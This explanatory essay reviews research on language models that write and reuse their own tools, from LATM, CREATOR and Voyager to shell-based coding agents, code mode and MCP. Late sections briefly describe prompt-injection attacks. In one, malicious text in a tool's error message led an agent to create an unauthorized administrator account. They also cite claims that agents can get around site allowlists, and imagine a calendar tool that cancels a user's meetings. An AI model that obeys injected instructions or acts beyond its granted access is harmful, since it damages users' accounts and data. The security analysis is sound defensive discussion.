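1. Developers have prepared tools for only a small share of the tasks that people bring to a model.
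2. Models can write code, and most tools are code.
3. Once code has passed its tests, a model can reuse it for much less than it costs to solve each task from scratch.

If all three are true, a model that writes its own tools should complete more tasks with fewer resources than one that depends on people to supply them.

### A tool for scheduling meetings

*Large Language Models as Tool Makers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a method called LATM, in which an expensive model makes each tool and a cheap one uses it. The expensive model was GPT-4, and the cheap one was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which cost less than a fifteenth as much per call.

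One of their tasks was to find a time for a meeting. A typical question gives two people's free times and asks for the earliest slot of one hour. Arranged by time of day, the details of one question look like this:

| Time | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00–11:00 | busy | free |
| 12:00–12:30 | free | free |
| 13:00–13:30 | free | free |
| 14:30–15:30 | free | busy |
| 15:30–16:30 | busy | free |
| 17:30–18:00 | free | free |

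A and B share three half-hours but no full hour, so the right answer is that no slot works.

To make the tool, GPT-4 first receives three questions of this kind with their answers, and an instruction to write a general Python function that solves them. If the function crashes, GPT-4 gets the error message and tries again, up to a limit of three retries. In simplified form, the finished function works like this:

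```python
from datetime import datetime, timedelta

def find_slot(a_free, b_free, minutes):
    def parse(slots):
        return [[datetime.strptime(t, "%H:%M") for t in slot] for slot in slots]

    needed = timedelta(minutes=minutes)
    for a in parse(a_free):
        for b in parse(b_free):
            begin = max(a[0], b[0])
            finish = min(a[1], b[1])
            if finish - begin >= needed:
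                return begin.strftime("%H:%M")
    return None
```

The function compares each of A's free periods with each of B's. Any overlap runs from the later start to the earlier end. If the overlap is long enough, the function returns its start time.

GPT-4 then tests the function on three new questions, including the one above. It turns each question into a call, runs it and compares the result with the known answer. If a test fails, GPT-4 may correct the call but not the function. Finally, it combines the function and the three worked calls into one text that becomes part of the prompt for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The cheap model only has to copy the times from each new question into a call, which a Python interpreter runs to work out the overlaps.

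Three test questions can't reveal much. For example, the function assumes that each person's free times are in chronological order. If B listed an afternoon slot before a morning one, the function could return the afternoon slot, and GPT-4 would notice only if a test question also listed times out of order. The error messages rarely helped either. The researchers saw the model use them to correct a mistake in only two of 60 attempts to make tools. The tests were mainly useful as examples of how to call the function.

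### Accuracy with and without the tools

The other five tasks came from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models. Each task had 240 test questions, and GPT-4 made all the tools in this comparison:

| Task | GPT-3.5 Turbo alone | GPT-3.5 Turbo with tool | GPT-4 alone | GPT-4 with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putting five objects in order from clues | 66.4% | 79.7% | 88.8% | 86.6% |
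| Tracking five objects as people swap them | 61.6% | 99.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Closing open brackets | 20.4% | 92.2% | 63.6% | 87.5% |
| Sorting words alphabetically | 59.2% | 98.3% | 90.9% | 99.1% |
| Finding a number from its remainders | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Finding a meeting time | 18.9% | 100% | 55.6% | 100% |

With a tool, the cheap model beat GPT-4 without one on four of the six tasks. The remainder task shows why. One question asks how many durians are in a basket of at most 1,188,877, given how many are left over when they are divided among 41 penguins, among 107 dinosaurs and among 271 elephants. The function GPT-4 wrote tries every number until one fits, which a computer can do in moments but a model can't do by writing text.

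The comparison favors the tools, however, because the models without tools had to answer directly on the remainder and meeting tasks, while on the other four they could write out their reasoning first. Cai and colleagues also didn't test a model that writes a new program for each question, so their results can't separate the benefit of reusing a tool from the benefit of running code.

A correct tool can still produce a wrong answer if the model calls it badly. On the bracket task, GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3.5 Turbo with the same tool because GPT-4 sometimes closed some brackets itself before passing the text to the function. Ada, a much smaller model, got none of the meeting questions right even with the function in its prompt.

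Making tools was harder than using them. GPT-4 produced a tool that passed its tests in 25 of 30 attempts, including three of five on scheduling meetings. GPT-3.5 Turbo succeeded every time on brackets, sorting and remainders, but failed all 15 attempts on the other three tasks, usually because its function worked only on the examples the model had seen. So in 2023 the second premise held for the best available model, but for a weaker one only on easy tasks.

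### Deciding when to write a new tool

In real use, different kinds of requests arrive mixed together, so LATM has a third model, the dispatcher, which compares each request with descriptions of the existing tools. If one fits, the dispatcher passes the request and the tool to the cheap model. If none fits, a powerful model or a person answers the request, and the system saves the request as an example. Once there are enough examples of the same kind, GPT-4 makes a tool from them.

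LATM acts as a cache of methods, so a function written for one pair of calendars also works for any other pair. An ordinary cache stores answers and helps only when somebody asks nearly the same question again.

GPT-3.5 Turbo worked well as a dispatcher on a small scale. It picked the right tool for 95 percent of requests when there were six to choose from, and in a separate test it correctly judged whether a request needed a new tool 96 percent of the time. *LLM With Tools*, a 2024 survey, questioned whether this accuracy would last as the collection grew, since every tool's description takes up space in the prompt. It suggested a search system that gives the dispatcher only the most relevant tools.

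The saved examples are a bigger problem, because a tool needs six of them with correct answers. GPT-4 alone got 55.6 percent of the meeting questions right. If its errors were independent, its chance of answering all six correctly would be 0.556^6, or about 3 percent. Letting it write out its reasoning would probably help, but for some tasks a person would still have to supply the answers. Those are also the tasks where a tool improves accuracy the most.

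### When a tool pays for itself

Cai and colleagues describe the saving in general terms. Without tools, the cost of n tasks grows with n times the price of a GPT-4 call. With tools, it grows with n times the price of a GPT-3.5 Turbo call, plus a one-time cost for GPT-4 to make the tool. They don't give total costs in dollars, but it is easy to calculate how many uses a tool needs before it saves money:

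```text
uses needed = M / (L − S)

M = cost of making the tool
L = large model's cost per task
S = small model's cost per task with the tool
```

Suppose, for illustration, that making a tool costs $0.50, the large model costs $0.03 per task, and the small model with the tool costs $0.002 per task. The tool saves $0.028 per task, and 0.50 / 0.028 is about 17.9, so it pays for itself on the 18th use. After 100 uses, the total cost, including making the tool, is $0.70, compared with $3.00 for the large model.

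Failed attempts and human work raise the number:

| What the tool costs to make (illustrative) | Uses needed |
|---|---|
| $0.50, if the first attempt succeeds | 18 |
| $0.83, if three attempts in five succeed | 30 |
| $10.50, if a programmer also spends $10 of working time checking it | 375 |
| $100, if a programmer writes the tool instead | 3,572 |

Checking by a person costs far more than everything else in the first three rows. LATM is cheap largely because nobody reads the function.

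The table also shows a tension between the first premise and the third. Nobody will have prepared a tool for a rare task, but one written by the model may never recover the cost of making it. A tool for a very common task will recover that cost many times over, but a developer has probably written one already. The argument works best for tasks in between, which on these figures are those that recur more than 18 times but fewer than about 3,600. This wide range may well include a lot of office work, but nobody knew how many tasks fell into it. Cai and colleagues complained of a lack of good datasets of everyday requests and generated the meeting questions themselves from a template.

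The formula also leaves out accuracy. On the ordering task, the cheap model with the tool was about nine percentage points less accurate than GPT-4 alone, and a wrong answer may cost the user much more than three cents.

### CREATOR: designing a tool before using it

*CREATOR* (Qian, Han and colleagues, 2023) includes the missing comparison with a fresh program for each question. The paper focuses mainly on accuracy. A model that designs a general method while also keeping track of the numbers in a particular question may make mistakes in either, so the researchers split the work into two steps.

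For a word problem that comes down to three equations with three unknowns and asks for the sum of the unknowns, the model first writes a function that solves any such system, without using the numbers in the question. It then receives the question and the function together and writes code that fills in the numbers and adds up the results. An interpreter runs all the code. If it crashes, the model receives the error message and can revise both the function and the code that uses it.

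The same model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, did all of this, and it wrote new tools for every question. The researchers tested it on MATH, a set of competition problems, and TabMWP, a set of school problems about tables. They also made a set of 2,000 unusual questions, the Creation Challenge, which existing tools and code packages were not supposed to solve directly. The table gives each method's score in its better setting, with or without written reasoning, and without hints:

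| Method | MATH | TabMWP | Creation Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning only | 37.9% | 75.2% | 32.7% |
| A prepared tool (WolframAlpha) | 43.0% | 79.6% | not tested |
| A program for each question, with error correction | 53.9% | 87.3% | 62.0% |
| A tool designed and used in one step | 57.2% | 93.5% | 64.5% |
| A tool designed first, then used (CREATOR) | 59.7% | 94.7% | 63.8% |

CREATOR beat WolframAlpha, a general calculation service, by 16.7 percentage points on MATH. However, 10.9 of those points came from letting the model write and correct an ordinary program. Writing the program as a general tool added 3.3 more, and separating the tool's design from its use added 2.5. On TabMWP, writing a tool mattered more and the separation mattered less. On the Creation Challenge, the separation helped only when the model also received hints about what the tool should do. These results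 support writing code much more strongly than they support CREATOR's way of dividing the work.

Tools that ran without errors also often gave wrong answers. On the Creation Challenge without hints, CREATOR produced a valid final answer for 98.7 percent of questions, but only 63.8 percent of answers were correct. The correction step starts when the code crashes, so it can't catch a function that runs but calculates the wrong thing.

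CREATOR relied partly on human help. Its prompts contained example tools that a model had drafted and the researchers had corrected. Without these examples, accuracy on MATH fell from 59.7 to 54.9 percent. The researchers also left out about a fifth of the questions in MATH and TabMWP, because only answers that are plain numbers are easy to grade automatically.

Qian and colleagues tested tool reuse separately. They built 100 groups of three questions, with each group applying the same idea, such as calculating a profit, in different settings. When the model wrote a new tool for every question, it got 63.0 percent right. When it could use a correct tool from one question on the other two in the group, it got 78.3 percent right. Reuse improved the results in 39 groups and made them worse in two.

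That is decent evidence that tools can be reused under favourable conditions. The researchers had designed the groups so that one tool would suit all three questions, and they knew which tools had given correct answers. A system in ordinary use has to find a suitable tool by itself, and it may store one that gives wrong answers.

### Voyager: a library that grows

In *Voyager*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when a model keeps adding to its tools. Their agent, also called Voyager, played Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials to make better equipment. GPT-4 controlled the player by writing JavaScript functions, which the researchers called skills.

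At each stage, GPT-4 proposes a task that suits the player's situation, such as making a stone shovel, and writes a function to do it. The game runs the function and returns error messages and comments such as "I cannot make stick because I need: 2 more planks". GPT-4, given a separate prompt, then uses the player's inventory and surroundings to judge whether the task succeeded. If it failed, GPT-4 suggests what to change. After four failed rounds, the agent moves on to another task.

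If the task succeeds, the function goes into the tool library with a description written by GPT-3.5. For a new task, the agent searches these descriptions for the five most relevant skills and puts their code in GPT-4's prompt, so new skills can call old ones. *LLM With Tools* proposed a similar search system a year later.

One of the published skills makes wooden planks. Shortened, it works like this:

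```javascript
async function craftWoodenPlanks(bot) {
  // logNames and plankNames list seven kinds of wood in the same order
  const log = logNames.find(name => countInInventory(bot, name) > 0);
  if (!log) {
    await mineWoodLog(bot);
  }
  const plank = plankNames[logNames.indexOf(log)];
  await craftItem(bot, plank, 1);
}
```

The skill calls mineWoodLog, another function for a smaller job, and craftItem, which the researchers wrote. It also has a bug that appears when the player has no logs. The function mines one but doesn't check the inventory again, so the variable "log" is still empty and the function fails when it tries to make planks without a wood type. It would pass its test if the player already had a log. In Minecraft this does little harm, because the player now has a log and a second attempt will work. Running a function a second time could be a serious mistake if it sends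 money or email.

Voyager found 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as the other agents. Those agents, including one based on ReAct, came from methods designed for text tasks, which the researchers had to adapt to Minecraft, so they were weak competitors. Comparing Voyager with a version of itself that had no library is more informative. The researchers emptied the player's inventory, moved it to a new world, and set four tasks it had not done before:

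| New task | Rounds with the library | Rounds without it |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond pickaxe | 19 | 36 (one of three runs failed) |
| Golden sword | 18 | 30 |
| Lava bucket | 21 | 27 |
| Compass | 18 | 26 |

Voyager's skill library also helped AutoGPT, a popular program that breaks a goal into smaller ones. AutoGPT failed all 12 attempts at these tasks on its own, but succeeded in four of 12 when Wang and colleagues gave it the library.

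The library made little difference to simple tasks. In the main experiment, Voyager needed 11 rounds to reach stone tools with the library and nine without it, a difference well within the variation between runs. The library helped later, when new skills could build on old ones, and without it the agent's progress levelled off. But each version had only three runs, and only one run with the library reached diamond tools.

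Other parts of the design were at least as important. Voyager found 73 percent fewer items when the researchers removed the check on whether a task had succeeded, and 93 percent fewer when they replaced the planned sequence of tasks with a random one. It also found 5.7 times as many items when GPT-4 wrote the code as when GPT-3.5 did, so it couldn't save money as LATM did, by handing the work to a cheaper model. Its library reduced the number of prompting rounds, but every round still used GPT-4.

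### Tasks with answers that can be checked

All three experiments depended on knowing whether a tool had worked. A meeting time is right or wrong, and so is the answer to a school maths problem. LATM needed its own solution to the meeting problem before it could grade the model's, so it calculated the correct times by intersecting the two people's free periods, which is also what GPT-4's function does.

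Minecraft is more open, but Voyager's instructions limited GPT-4 to tasks that it could verify from the player's status, which ruled out building, placing and trading, among other things. The check was also sometimes wrong. For example, it didn't recognise that spider string in the inventory meant the player had beaten a spider.

Many everyday requests have no such answer. The meeting function finds the earliest time that suits both people, but the user may know that Anya hates early mornings. A test would catch this only if somebody had thought to include it. Cai and colleagues acknowledged that judging model-written tools in real settings remained a challenge, and said they had not examined safety in depth, though later researchers did.

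AI companies have since replaced all the models in these experiments, so the scores reflect how models performed in 2023. Coding agents now routinely write and run code.

### Computation and access

The argument has another limit that better models don't remove. Writing a function gives a model a new way to compute something, but not data it lacks, a password, or anyone's permission. In the meeting task, the question already included both people's free times, so the function didn't have to get them from a calendar. To arrange coffee with Anya, the model would need to know when she was free, which it couldn't work out just by writing better Python.

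The same division runs through all three experiments. Qian and colleagues give an example in which the model writes a tool that calculates an average temperature, but the temperatures come from a weather service that the model had been given. Voyager's skills likewise rest on functions written by the researchers and on Mineflayer, an existing package for controlling a Minecraft player:

| Task | What the model can write | What somebody else must provide |
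|---|---|---|
| Arrange a meeting | A comparison of free times | Access to both calendars |
| Report the average temperature | The calculation | A weather service |
| Make planks in Minecraft | The order of the steps | Functions that control the player |
| Pay a bill | The arithmetic and the payment request | Access to the account and permission to spend |

A model can write a valid request to transfer money, but the bank will reject it without the right credentials. So the first premise combines two different shortages, one of code and one of access. Writing a tool solves the problem if nobody has programmed the calculation, but it should not help if nobody has given the model access to the account, unless the code finds a stolen password or a security flaw.

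Many early plugins were useful mainly because they gave ChatGPT access to outside services. ChatGPT could have written its own code to sort restaurants by price, but it needed OpenTable to make a booking. A model that writes its own tools has the same limit, because the restaurant still decides whose bookings to accept.

None of the scored tasks in the three experiments needed access to anyone's account, so a bad function could waste time or give a wrong answer but couldn't spend money or send mail. That limit disappears once a function has access to an account. For example, a function that is meant to find a free hour and has the password for the user's calendar could cancel the user's other meetings to create one.

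## Agents that write code instead of calling prepared tools

Coding agents write functions on computers that hold the user's files, passwords and signed-in accounts, so the limit that kept the 2023 experiments harmless doesn't apply to them. One of these agents is Pi, whose editing tool some newer Claude models handled badly. Mario Zechner wrote Pi to replace Claude Code, because Claude Code's instructions and tools changed with every release, and the model's behavior changed with them. He describes Pi in *What I learned building an opinionated and minimal coding agent* (Zechner, 2025).

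Pi gives the model four tools. "Read" opens a file, "write" creates or overwrites one, "edit" replaces an exact piece of text, and "bash" runs any shell command. Their definitions and Pi's instructions together take fewer than 1,000 tokens. Pi has no built-in support for MCP, and Zechner says it never will. When he wants the agent to do something new, such as search the web, he gives it a small command-line program with a README that explains how to use it.

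OpenClaw, the assistant whose registry attracted many malicious skills, connects a chat app to an agent built from Pi's components. The agent writes and runs whatever code seems necessary to handle a message.

### Asking Pi to extend itself

The idea behind Pi is that when the agent can't do something yet, the user asks it to write an extension instead of looking for one to download (Ronacher, *Pi*, 2026). Ronacher uses Pi almost exclusively and wrote none of his extensions himself.

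One of these extensions is a to-do list. Ronacher wanted it on his own computer, where both he and the agent could change it, so he told Pi to make it. He doesn't reproduce that session, but he describes the general process. The agent can read the documentation and example extensions that come with Pi before it writes the code. Pi can then load the new code without ending the session, so the agent tests the extension, corrects it and reloads it until it works.

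The finished extension keeps each item as a text file in a folder called .pi/todos. Ronacher types /todos to see the list, while the agent has a tool for reading and changing it. An agent can also claim an item, which marks it as in progress.

If an extension breaks, Ronacher can start a branch of the conversation, have the agent repair the code there, and return to where he left off. Pi adds a summary of the branch, so the error messages and failed attempts don't fill the context window of the main task.

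This is hard with ordinary tools, because most AI companies' systems load tool definitions when a session starts. Changing them halfway through discards the cached copy of the conversation and can confuse the model about its earlier calls. The to-do list is the only extra tool that Ronacher loads at the start. His other extensions mostly change what he sees and does himself. For example, /answer collects the questions in the agent's last reply and puts them in a form.

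The agent wrote and tested this code, and Ronacher judged it mainly by using it. He doesn't say how much of it he read. Using it is probably a good enough test for a to-do list, since he would soon notice a missing item, but he would be much less likely to notice if an extension also copied his files to another computer.

### What tool definitions cost

One argument for this design is that tool definitions take up space in the context window. Suppose an agent has 50 tools and each definition takes 400 tokens. The definitions then take up 20,000 tokens before any work begins, or a tenth of a 200,000-token window. The harness sends them again with every request, so over 30 requests the model processes 600,000 tokens of definitions, although AI companies usually charge less for cached text.

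An agent could instead start with a 20-token summary of each tool and read the full description of only the two it needs. It would then use 50 × 20 + 2 × 400 = 1,800 tokens.

The figure of 400 tokens per tool is low for some MCP servers. Zechner measured two popular ones for controlling a web browser. Playwright's had 21 tools that took 13,700 tokens, and Chrome DevTools' had 26 that took 18,000, an average of 650 to 700 tokens per tool. According to Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform*, definitions and results together can take more than 50,000 tokens before an agent reads the user's request.

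This supports loading tool definitions later, but not necessarily having the model write code. A harness can search a large collection of tools, show the model a few of them, and still have it make ordinary function calls.

### Combining steps in a program

Code has a clearer advantage when one tool's result goes into another. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* gives the example of a user who asks an agent to take a meeting transcript from Google Drive and attach it to a customer record in Salesforce. With ordinary calls, the harness puts the transcript into the model's context, and the model has to write out the whole text again as an argument to the second tool. For a two-hour meeting, this could add 50,000 tokens, and the model might make a mistake while copying.

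A model that can write code needs only a few lines:

```typescript
const transcript = await drive.getDocument({ id: "sales-call" });

await salesforce.updateRecord({
  id: "lead-118",
  fields: { notes: transcript.text }
});

console.log(`Saved ${transcript.text.length} characters`);
```

The transcript goes from one service to the other without passing through the model, which receives only the last line's output. Programs can also repeat a step, wait for something to happen or pick five rows out of a spreadsheet of 10,000, all without another request to the model.

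Code that worked is also easy to keep. *Your MCP Doesn't Need 30 Tools* (Ronacher, 2025) describes an MCP server whose only tool is a Python interpreter that keeps its state between calls. Ronacher asked Claude to find out why a small program was crashing. Claude used the interpreter to operate a debugger and found the fault in about 45 seconds. Ronacher then had Claude save the steps as a script, which produced the same diagnosis in a new session with one call in under five seconds.

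He counts about seven calls in the first run, but his published transcript shows 14 calls to the interpreter, so the saving may have been larger than he claims. But the script repeats only one investigation of one program. By the same break-even reasoning as for LATM, it is worth writing only if somebody has to debug that program again.

### Familiar languages

The remaining argument is about training. Varda and Pai of Cloudflare, which runs websites and programs on its network, point out in *Code Mode* that models have read real code from millions of open-source projects, but most of the tool calls they have seen are artificial examples made for training. Varda and Pai compare tool calling to having Shakespeare write a play in Mandarin after a month of lessons.

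The comparison made more sense when tool calling was new. AI companies have since used a lot of reinforcement learning to train models to call tools, and Zechner says this training is why Pi needs so few instructions. The advantage of writing code also depends on how well the model knows the packages it uses. Ronacher's debugging example worked well because the model already knew pexpect, an old and widely used Python package for operating other programs. He found that models did less well with packages they had never seen, though they could use ordinary Python to explore them.

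Command-line programs also cause problems for agents. They differ between operating systems, and Ronacher saw Claude models have trouble passing line breaks to a shell command. In one test, the agent renamed a terminal session halfway through and then lost track of it.

### The companies' figures

Researchers had compared code with JSON calls before these products existed. According to *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, CodeAct (Xingyao Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that models writing code succeeded up to 20 percent more often on tasks with several tools and needed 30 percent fewer turns. The models it tested are now old.

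Cloudflare introduced Code Mode in September 2025. It converts an MCP server's tools into functions in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with declared types, and gives the model one tool that runs code. Varda and Pai report that this let agents handle more tools, and more complicated ones, but they give no measurements.

In November 2025 Anthropic calculated that code could reduce the tokens for a task from 150,000 to 2,000, which it called a saving of 98.7 percent in time and cost. The percentage is right for the tokens, but it comes from the company's own example, not an average over many tasks. Time and cost may not fall by the same proportion, because the model has to write the program, and AI companies usually charge more for the tokens a model writes than for those it reads.

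Cloudflare later applied the method to its own services. In the company broadcast *Code Mode* (not the earlier post of that name), Tomé and Curry say an agent can reach all 2,500-plus operations in Cloudflare's API through two tools that take about 1,000 tokens. Defining a separate tool for each operation, at 400 tokens each, would have taken about a million. This shows that the definitions can fit in a model's context, but not that models use such a large API correctly.

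### Independent comparisons

In 2026, several groups with no such product to sell compared code with ordinary tool calls. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, by researchers at the accounting and consulting firm PwC, gave 14 models 309 tasks from the Berkeley leaderboard. Eleven did at least as well with code as with JSON, but the average over all 14 was slightly lower with code, at 77.0 percent compared with 78.6.

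Three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini, account for this. Each lost 20 to 27 points because it often wrote the characters "\n" where the program needed an actual line break. The other 11 models averaged 82.3 percent with code and 78.0 percent with JSON. The researchers attribute the difference to model generation, but GPT-5.4-mini came out after GPT-5 and GPT-5-nano, which didn't have this problem. The test also counted a crash as a failure without letting the model correct its code, which an agent can normally do.

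Code helped more when a task needed very many calls at once. Claude Sonnet 5 reliably made as many as 70 JSON calls in one reply, but when a task needed 100, it never made all of them. With code, it made all 100 by writing a loop. GPT-5.6 Sol made all 100 with either JSON or code.

The functions in this experiment only returned their own arguments, so it couldn't test whether a program handles real results properly. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) used ten working MCP servers and 34 tasks. Writing code reduced tokens, average time and turns, and quality was similar for most tasks. Quality was worse for some tasks that involved three servers, typically because the model had left a condition out of its program. An agent that makes one call at a time can notice an unexpected result and change its plan. But there were only four such tasks,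 and the models were GPT-4o and two versions of GPT-4.1.

Rai (2026), in *Beyond Plain MCP*, tested more recent models that anyone can download. An independent researcher, he simulated 12 servers with 42 tools and fixed his main analysis before running the 119 final tasks. One version of the code condition told the model what each tool would return, for example a list of invoices with certain fields. The other gave only the arguments and a very general type for the result:

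| Model | Ordinary calls | Code, with results described | Code, without the descriptions | Tokens saved by code with descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.7% | 99.2% | 97.5% | 84% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 86.6% | 89.1% | 66.4% | 70% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 36.1% | 55.5% | 16.0% | 90% |

Gemma's small improvement over ordinary calls could be due to chance. But without the descriptions, both Gemma and Nemotron did far worse with code than with ordinary calls, probably because a model making one call at a time sees each result before it writes the next call, while a program has to handle results the model hasn't seen. MCP lets developers describe what their tools return but doesn't require it. Rai wrote his descriptions by hand, so it is unclear how much the ones on real servers would help.

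Rai also tested a small model that picked the relevant tools before the main model made ordinary calls. This reduced Qwen's token use by 43 percent, about half the reduction from writing code, and didn't improve its success rate. So at least for Qwen, loading fewer definitions explains only part of the benefit of writing code.

With 200 tools, ordinary calls used about 148,000 tokens per task, while code used 7,800. With 2,000 tools, the definitions no longer fit in Qwen's context window, but the code version still completed nine out of ten tasks. These larger tests had only ten tasks each, and all of Rai's tasks came from 21 templates in a simulated company where tools responded instantly.

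The choice seems to matter less for programming itself, because coding agents already had a shell and so had less to gain. In *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, Yang, Yu and Desell (2026) restricted Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to running code. On a set of real software problems, the restriction clearly affected Codex's cost, but the difference for Claude Code could have been due to chance. Rai summarises the study as finding lower costs and equal success rates.

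Together, these studies support the companies' claim that code saves tokens when there are many tools or large results. The evidence that code makes agents more accurate is weaker, and the results depend on the model and on how well developers have described the tools.

### What a shell can reach

An agent with a shell can do anything the user's account on the computer can do, instead of being limited to a fixed list of tools. Pi runs commands without asking permission or checking them for danger.

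Zechner chose this deliberately. He argues that once an agent can write and run code, "it's pretty much game over", and that most of the protections in other coding agents are for show. Blocking the network would prevent data theft but make the agent mostly useless, and an agent can find ways around a list of permitted sites. He advises people who are uncomfortable with this to run Pi in a container, which separates it from the rest of the computer. Pi can also run with only tools that read and search files, though he doubts users will be happy with that.

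Ronacher had made a similar argument in 2025. He thought it made little sense to worry about an MCP server that runs Python when the agent could already run any command in a shell.

That is a good argument about coding agents, but it doesn't apply to agents with a short list of tools. An agent that can only look up orders and issue refunds could do much more damage if it were given an interpreter with network access. Even for coding agents, a protection that an attacker can sometimes defeat may still prevent accidents, such as deleting the wrong folder.

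A container limits the damage to what the user puts inside it. That usually includes the project the agent is working on, and often the passwords needed to test it. The 2023 code interpreter avoided most of this risk because it had no internet access, but Pi's users expect Pi to install packages and contact services.

### Code that nobody has read

Generated code also accumulates faster than people can check it. Odendahl (2025), in *MCPs are Boring*, demonstrated a JavaScript interpreter connected to a database of companies. After Claude Sonnet 4 answered some questions, he asked it to save the useful code as a function, and it saved 15 functions. He then had it build a website on top of them that let people edit the database without the model.

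He presented this as a strength, which it is for a prototype, but anyone who relies on that website relies on 15 functions they may never have looked at. In *Building pi in a World of Slop*, Zechner (2026) argues for small, well-defined tasks, careful review and a person who takes responsibility for the code. Pi doesn't enforce any of this. Ronacher's /review extension has an agent check the code before a person does, and he tells the agent to point out any newly added packages.

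Ronacher has his agent write skills instead of downloading them. This protects him from skills like the malicious ones on ClawHub, because no stranger wrote the code. It doesn't protect him from a prompt injection that the agent reads while writing a skill, or from a malicious package that the new code installs. Ronacher also suggests pointing the agent at somebody else's extension and asking for a similar one with changes. The agent then reads a stranger's text, though it doesn't have to run the stranger's code.

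Many users don't follow this approach anyway, to judge by the rapid growth of OpenClaw's public registry.

### Why companies want shared tools

Personal scripts work better for one programmer than for a company. If the agents of 200 employees each write a program for updating Salesforce, every program needs a credential, and an administrator who wants to withdraw a credential has to know where it is. If Salesforce renames a field, the programs fail one by one, and each agent has to repair its own.

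Recording what an agent did is also harder when it writes code. A log of shell commands might show only that the agent ran update.py, and the file may have changed since. An MCP server can record which tool an agent called, with which arguments and for which user. It also lets the company change permissions in one place. Nordic APIs' *How Code Mode Builds on MCP for Agent Tooling* notes that organisations with strict security or legal requirements may need to audit generated code or have people review it, which would take up some of the time saved by having agents write code.

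MCP gives every service the same way to handle sign-in and describe what it offers, which is the strongest reason to keep it even if models write code instead of calling tools directly. Varda and Pai, who think models should write code, still use MCP for this reason. Willison no longer uses it with coding agents because he finds command-line programs more effective, but he controls his own computer and doesn't have to manage anyone else's access.

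### Code that calls MCP tools

Cloudflare's Code Mode therefore combines the two. The model's program runs in a sandbox and can reach anything outside it only by calling the functions that represent MCP tools. The harness adds the user's credential to each call, so, as in Anthropic's hosted service, the model's code can't leak it.

Since at least March 2026, Cloudflare has offered code mode to companies through portals that collect many MCP servers behind one address. Cloudflare's *Code mode for MCP server portals* (2026) describes the feature as on by default. An agent that supports it sees one tool for running code instead of every tool on every server. Pi's users can get something similar with mcporter, a separate program that turns MCP tools into shell commands. OpenClaw also uses mcporter. But Pi still has its shell, so mcporter adds tools without restricting what the agent can do.

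The combination may also reduce prompt injection in some cases. If the meeting transcript contains an attacker's instructions, the model never reads them, because the program moves the text straight into Salesforce. But the model may read them if the program prints the transcript or crashes with part of it in the error message. Felendler and colleagues showed that malicious text in a tool's error message could make an agent create an unauthorized administrator account when it rewrote its failed program. They consider this attack exclusive to agents that write code, which seems too strong, since agents that make ordinary tool calls also read error messages and act on them.

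In a trial with Qwen, Rai found that attacks hidden in tool results succeeded in 14.8 percent of runs with ordinary tool calls and 9.3 percent when the model wrote code instead. With only 108 runs of each kind, the difference could easily be due to chance.

A program can still misuse the tools it has, for example by copying the company's files to a public channel, and it can repeat a mistake much faster than a model making one call at a time. Because every call passes through the harness, a developer could make the harness ask for the user's approval before each email. The user would then have to approve 500 requests when a program emails 500 customers. Alternatively, the harness could show the user the code and ask for approval once, before the program runs.

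## Later tests of whether model-written tools stay useful and safe

The 2023 argument for model-written tools depends on keeping and reusing them. A function that nobody has read is a bigger worry when the agent keeps reusing it than when it runs the function once and discards it. By 2024 several systems with tool libraries like Voyager's had reported better scores, but the reports mostly gave accuracy and didn't count how often the model reused a stored tool.

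### How often agents reuse stored tools

Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024), in *Library Learning Doesn't*, counted how often two systems that solve mathematical problems reused what they had learned. One of them, LEGO-Prover, writes proofs that a program can check, and stores lemmas (small proven results) for later proofs. It had learned more than 20,000 lemmas, but only 1,233 appeared in the prompts that led to its final proofs, and exactly one appeared word for word in two solutions. Counting lemmas whose name appeared in a second solution raised the total to six.

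The other system, TroVE, writes Python functions for word problems. It generates 15 programs for each problem and takes the most common answer. Five don't use its library of stored functions, five create a new function, and five use a stored one. After 3,201 test questions, TroVE had stored 15 functions and reused them in three correct solutions.

The papers on both systems had still reported better scores than simpler methods. To find out why, researchers prevented reuse and left most of each system unchanged. When each theorem had its own separate library, LEGO-Prover solved one fewer problem, though this test covered only 12 problems. TroVE without its library, but still with 15 attempts, did better than the full system on three of the four subjects. In number theory it got 29.0 percent right, compared with 25.8 percent for the full system. The gains therefore probably came from making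 many attempts, voting on the answer and correcting errors.

In a follow-up, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025), in *LLM Library Learning Fails*, compared LEGO-Prover with a simpler method that asks the model directly for a proof. LEGO-Prover had looked better partly because each of its attempts used about six times as much computation (14 times with o3-mini), much of it spent on improving the library in the background:

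| Model and share of the test problems | Direct method | LEGO-Prover, same number of attempts | LEGO-Prover, same computing budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, all | 35.9% | 25.8% | 17.5% |
| GPT-4o, 20% | 23.1% | 29.3% | 23.8% |
| o3-mini, 10% | 19.4% | 27.8% | 15.3% |

They also looked for looser reuse, in which the model adapts a lemma instead of copying it. The lemmas LEGO-Prover retrieved tended to resemble parts of one proof, but they were no more likely than other stored lemmas to resemble parts of two proofs. This suggests that most were too specific to help again.

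This is strong evidence against these two systems, but weaker evidence against storing tools in general. The researchers suspect that the problems in MATH, the set they used for TroVE, are too varied for reuse to help, and that standard Python packages already contain most of what the problems have in common. Reuse did help in the 2023 CREATOR experiments, where Qian and colleagues had written groups of questions around a shared idea. The benefit of storing tools therefore depends a lot on how much the tasks repeat.

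### Merging, rejecting and hiding tools

Some newer systems are designed to keep the tool library small and useful. *Beyond Static Tools* (2026), a study of scientific questions, measures tool reuse at thresholds of one, two, five and ten uses. Its system does not store a new tool if its similarity to an existing one is above 0.8, where 1 is the highest possible score. This avoids duplicates, but a corrected version of a faulty tool will usually be very similar to the original. Unless the system has another way to update tools, the rule could block the correction and leave the faulty tool in the library.

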